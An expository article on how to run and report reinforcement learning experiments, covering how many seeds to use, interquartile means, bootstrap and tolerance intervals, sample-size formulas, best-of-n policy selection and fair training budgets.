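In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, all from leading venues or frequently cited. Of these, 38 did not discuss multiple runs, 6 did so partially, and 22 analysed the variation between runs. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least 5 runs and encourage 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

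### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal and colleagues studied how much published comparisons depend on which few runs the researchers happened to get. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which an agent can practise for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and scored each trained policy over 100 episodes. They then repeatedly drew small groups from these 100 runs and calculated the score a paper would have reported from each group.

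Papers on this benchmark usually averaged the runs on each game and reported the median over the 26 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. This median varied widely from one group of runs to another. It was also biased. For one algorithm, SPR, the typical median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the typical median with 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's advantage over a rival. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a precise median needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough.

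Further errors arose because some papers reported the score at the end of training, while others reported a maximum over training or over several runs. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way CURL had been scored, DER did far better than CURL's published result, and their own runs of the two algorithms also strongly favoured DER.

#### Three tools for small numbers of runs

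Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools for summarizing a few runs on many tasks. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) is the average of the scores from all tasks and runs after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. This keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the result, as they can with an ordinary mean. The IQM uses half of the scores, whereas a median over tasks depends on the scores of only one or two tasks. Zero scores on nearly half the tasks can leave the median unchanged, but they lower the IQM considerably.

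A *stratified bootstrap interval* shows how uncertain such a summary is. With N runs per task, a program draws N scores at random from each task's runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. On Atari 100k, these intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

A *performance profile* is a curve that gives, for every score τ, the fraction of runs that beat it:

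F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ 1[xₘₙ > τ]

M is the number of tasks, xₘₙ is the score of run n on task m, and the bracket is 1 if the score is above τ and 0 otherwise. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, the first algorithm is better at every level. The curves often cross, and then the ranking depends on which level of performance matters.

With these tools, many published improvements looked doubtful. On six Control Suite tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that a run of the newer algorithm would beat a run of the older one. For several published improvements, it was only 50–70%. These improvements could still be real. If two algorithms have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and one has a mean half a standard deviation higher,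 a run of the better algorithm beats a run of the other only 64% of the time. But someone who trains only once has little assurance of benefiting from such an improvement.

### What these summaries hide from someone who needs one policy

The three tools compare algorithms across a benchmark. But someone who will deploy one policy for one task needs to know how often training fails on that task and how much the successful policies differ.

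The IQM can hide failures completely. If 20 of 100 runs on a task score 0 and the others score 850, the IQM is 850, the same as if none had failed. With 30 failures it is still 765, although the mean is 595. Patterson and colleagues object to using the IQM on a single task for this reason. They saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. Some agents in a simulated cliff world learned to jump off the cliff immediately, and some spacecraft in a landing task flew away. Patterson and colleagues consider the IQM most useful across collections of tasks, where it limits the influence of games that are trivial or practically impossible.

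A performance profile pooled across tasks includes failures but may not show which runs or tasks they came from. Suppose 10% of all scores are close to zero. If one run in ten fails on every task, training three policies and testing them briefly almost removes the problem. If every run fails on the same tenth of the tasks, more seeds won't help. Both cases can produce the same curve, so a user needs a separate profile for each task.

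A confidence interval for the mean doesn't measure the spread between runs either, because it narrows as runs are added. For the earlier algorithm, whose runs score 0 with probability 30% and 850 otherwise, the usual 95% interval typically extends about 280 points on either side of the mean with ten runs, 77 with 100 and 24 with 1,000, but the next run still has a 30% chance of scoring 0.

In a real example from the cybersecurity review, McFadden and colleagues tested an agent that looks for security holes in websites, running it 20 times with its original inputs and 20 times with more detailed ones. The average share of holes found rose from 75.2% (95% interval 59.4–90.9%) to 85.3% (76.7–94.0%). If these are ordinary t intervals, the standard deviations between runs were about 34 and 18 percentage points. Because no run can find more than 100% of the holes, a standard deviation of 34 is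 possible only if some runs fell well below 59%, the lower end of the first interval. The rise in the average is only about 1.2 times its standard error, which is weak evidence that the more detailed inputs helped.

Standard errors are even easier to misread. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting them because a band of one standard error on either side of the mean is a confidence interval with a low confidence level. If scores are normally distributed, the band contains the true mean about 66% of the time with ten runs and 58% with three.

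### Tolerance intervals

For readers who care about individual policies, Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval*, which covers a chosen share of all the policies an algorithm would produce, with a chosen level of confidence. With more runs, the interval approaches the true range for that share instead of shrinking to zero width.

The simplest version runs from the worst observed run to the best. Whatever the shape of the distribution, this range covers at least a share β of all policies with confidence

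1 − Nβᴺ⁻¹ + (N − 1)βᴺ

The subtracted part, Nβᴺ⁻¹ − (N − 1)βᴺ, is the probability that N runs together span less than a share β of the distribution.

| Number of runs | Share of policies covered, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 46 | 90% |
| 93 | 95% |

Five runs are therefore almost useless for this purpose. A user who worries only about bad policies needs somewhat fewer runs than the table lists, because 29 runs are enough for 95% confidence that at least 90% of policies are no worse than the worst one observed.

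A confidence interval can't account for failures that are missing from the sample. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs on a navigation task did very badly. A sample of ten runs includes none of these about 60% of the time. In the ten-run sample they show, every run did well, and four of the intervals they calculated for the mean missed the true value. On this task, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. They conclude that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few if the distribution is very lopsided.

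A short time limit on episodes can also make an algorithm look more consistent. Patterson and colleagues trained agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. With the short limits, an agent that got stuck lost much less reward, so the average looked better and the runs looked more alike.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a true difference d between the averages of two algorithms, each trained with n seeds, and scores have a standard deviation s between runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). A test at the usual 5% level counts a difference as real if it is more than z_a = 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. For the measured difference to pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another z_b = 0.84 standard deviations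 above it. Setting d = (z_a + z_b) s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to language models. With s = 0.05, or 5 percentage points of accuracy, the formula gives these numbers.

| Improvement to detect | Seeds for each algorithm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | about 99 |

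Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. Verma notes that many published improvements are about 2 points and rest on one to three seeds.

The s in the formula has to come from separate training runs, not from differences between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a small test set. In the two-part model, s² is B + W/m, so extra test episodes can't reduce it below B. The number of seeds needed is also very sensitive to errors in s. A standard deviation calculated from five runs is typically off by about a third, and if the true value is a third higher, the experiment needs nearly twice as many seeds.

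Comparing algorithms takes many more runs when some runs fail. The algorithm that fails 30% of the time has a standard deviation of 390 points, so detecting a 100-point difference between two such algorithms takes about 240 runs of each. If a repair removes the failures and reduces the standard deviation to 50, the formula gives four runs of each. In practice a few more would be needed, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. Verma reports a similar reduction with a version of training that stored the model's weights in fewer bits. Its standard deviation was about a third as large, and the number of seeds needed for the same claim fell from 56 to about 7.

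#### An effect that changed sign

Testing a single run on many examples can produce strong statistical evidence for a conclusion that does not hold for the next seed. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. To measure how much its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with meaningless filler, and compared how often the decision changed. A positive score means that cutting the reasoning off changed fewer decisions than replacing it with filler.

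With a reward for accuracy alone, three seeds scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.020, 0.0015 and less than 0.000001. The tests used the examples as the sample, so they showed how each trained model behaves on such examples, but not what the reward tends to produce. Using the three runs as the sample instead gives an average of +0.029 and a 95% interval from about −0.20 to +0.26.

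Mendi and Bent also tried a reward that encouraged the model to depend on its reasoning, and the runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. A researcher with one run of each kind could have found this reward better by 0.18 or worse by 0.047, depending on the seeds. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the individual example, should be the unit of analysis when comparing rewards.

### The dispute over reporting the best run

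The usual advice is to report all runs, because a researcher can raise the score of the best run just by training more seeds. Clary and colleagues also point out that choosing an algorithm by its maximum score rewards high variance rather than high expected value.

But an average over all runs can mislead someone who discards the failures. The algorithm that fails 30% of the time, A, averages 595, while a user who keeps the best of five policies can expect about 848. The average can also lead that user to choose the wrong algorithm. Suppose another algorithm, B, never fails, and its policies' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 750 and a standard deviation of 50. The table compares A and B, assuming that testing always identifies the best policy.

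| Runs trained | Expected score of the policy kept, A | Chance that A leaves only failures | Expected score of the policy kept, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 595 | 30% | 750 |
| 2 | 773 | 9% | 778 |
| 3 | 827 | 2.7% | 792 |
| 5 | 848 | 0.2% | 808 |

B is the better choice for someone who trains once. With three training runs and the ability to select the best policy, a user gets a higher expected score from A, though a 2.7% risk of having no working policy may still be too high. The high variance that Clary and colleagues warn about is an advantage for a user who can discard the bad results.

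Both sides are right about different methods, and a researcher can settle the dispute by treating the selection as part of the method. Henderson and colleagues allow this when they recommend averaging over seeds "unless random seed selection is explicitly part of the algorithm". Patterson and colleagues say that when the goal is to solve a simulated task, tuning should count as part of the algorithm and of the computation it requires. The researcher then reports the method as "train n policies, validate each for m episodes, keep one", and averages the true performance of the policy it keeps.

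Patterson and colleagues also distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations of engineered systems. In a demonstration, a team may show just its best controller, as long as it claims only that this controller works.

### Testing the whole procedure

Repeating the procedure many times from scratch would show how well it works, but if n is five, 50 repetitions take 250 training runs. Resampling gives an estimate from far fewer runs.

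Suppose a researcher has trained N policies and knows their true performances, sorted from worst to best as x₍₁₎ to x₍N₎. The expected best of n policies drawn at random from these is

Σ x₍ᵢ₎ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Policy i is the best of the group if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 policies below it, and the fraction is the probability of this. For the five policies worth 900, 880, 870, 300 and 20, the average is 594, the expected best of two is 828 and the expected best of three is 891.

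If policies either work or fail, and c of the N work, the chance that a group of n includes at least one that works is

1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

Verma recommends the same kind of estimate for language models, where it gives the chance that at least one of several answers to a question is right.

These formulas assume perfect selection. To include the mistakes that come from using only m validation episodes, the researcher can simulate the selection:

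1. Train N policies, for example 50, with different seeds.
2. Run each policy for a set of validation episodes and a separate, larger set of test episodes.
3. Draw n policies at random, without repeats, and m validation returns for each.
4. Apply the selection rule and record the chosen policy's average over its test episodes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.

The average of the recorded scores estimates the procedure's expected performance, and their 5th percentile and the share of failures describe the risk. The same data can be reused for other values of n and m, or for a rule that tests the finalists for longer. Recording the validation score in step 4 instead of the test score would bias every result through the winner's curse. Published data with only one score per run have this problem too, unless each score averages enough episodes to make the noise negligible.

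Patterson and colleagues use a similar method for tuning. Researchers often try many settings with a few seeds each, then run the winning setting with many new seeds. The new runs measure that setting accurately, but another search might have picked a different one. Patterson and colleagues therefore resample the runs for every setting and choose again each time, so that the reported uncertainty includes variation in which setting is chosen.

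Resampling thousands of times doesn't create new evidence. Fifty runs contain only ten separate groups of five, so the resampled groups overlap heavily. A small set of runs gives an especially poor estimate of the risk that every run in a group fails. With a true failure rate of 30%, three runs all fail 2.7% of the time. But a set of ten runs includes two or fewer failures 38% of the time, and the estimated risk is then zero because no group of three drawn from the set can consist entirely of failures. Bootstrapping the N runs and repeating the whole calculation gives a rough interval for the results, but it can't add a kind of failure that never occurred in those runs.

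Most users train only the few policies they need, so they can't do this calculation. They can still report exactly how they chose a policy and how it did on fresh test episodes, without predicting what a repeat would produce.

### Giving rivals the same budget

Comparing the best of five runs of one algorithm with a single run of another is unfair. Even if the algorithms are identical and their scores follow a bell curve, the first will look better by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

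When a method trains several policies and selects one, the competing method should get the same total amount of training and be allowed to divide it in whatever way works best. If the first method trains five policies for a million steps each, the other might also train five, or train one policy for five million steps. If the single long run does better, selection was not the best use of those steps. Validation episodes should count toward the total too. On a robot, they should also have their own limit, because extra computing can't replace time on the robot.

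For tuning, Patterson and colleagues recommend trying at least the same number of settings for every algorithm, or giving an automatic tuning program the same number of attempts and seeds for each. This doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because researchers know their own algorithm better and have usually spent months adjusting it. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, a new method seemed much better than DQN on the spacecraft task until they retuned DQN, whose settings had come from another task. They suggest comparing with an established algorithm on tasks where its developers showed it works well.

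### What to state

A report on a chosen policy should include:

- the number of runs trained, including failed and abandoned ones, and what varied between them
- every run's score, or at least the number of failures and a measure of spread such as the min-max IPR-90
- the candidates, the number of validation episodes for each, their starting states and time limit, and the selection rule
- the chosen policy's average and failure count on fresh test episodes, with the number of episodes
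- for claims about the procedure, its expected result and failure risk, and the number of runs behind the estimate
- the total training, tuning and validation budget for every method compared
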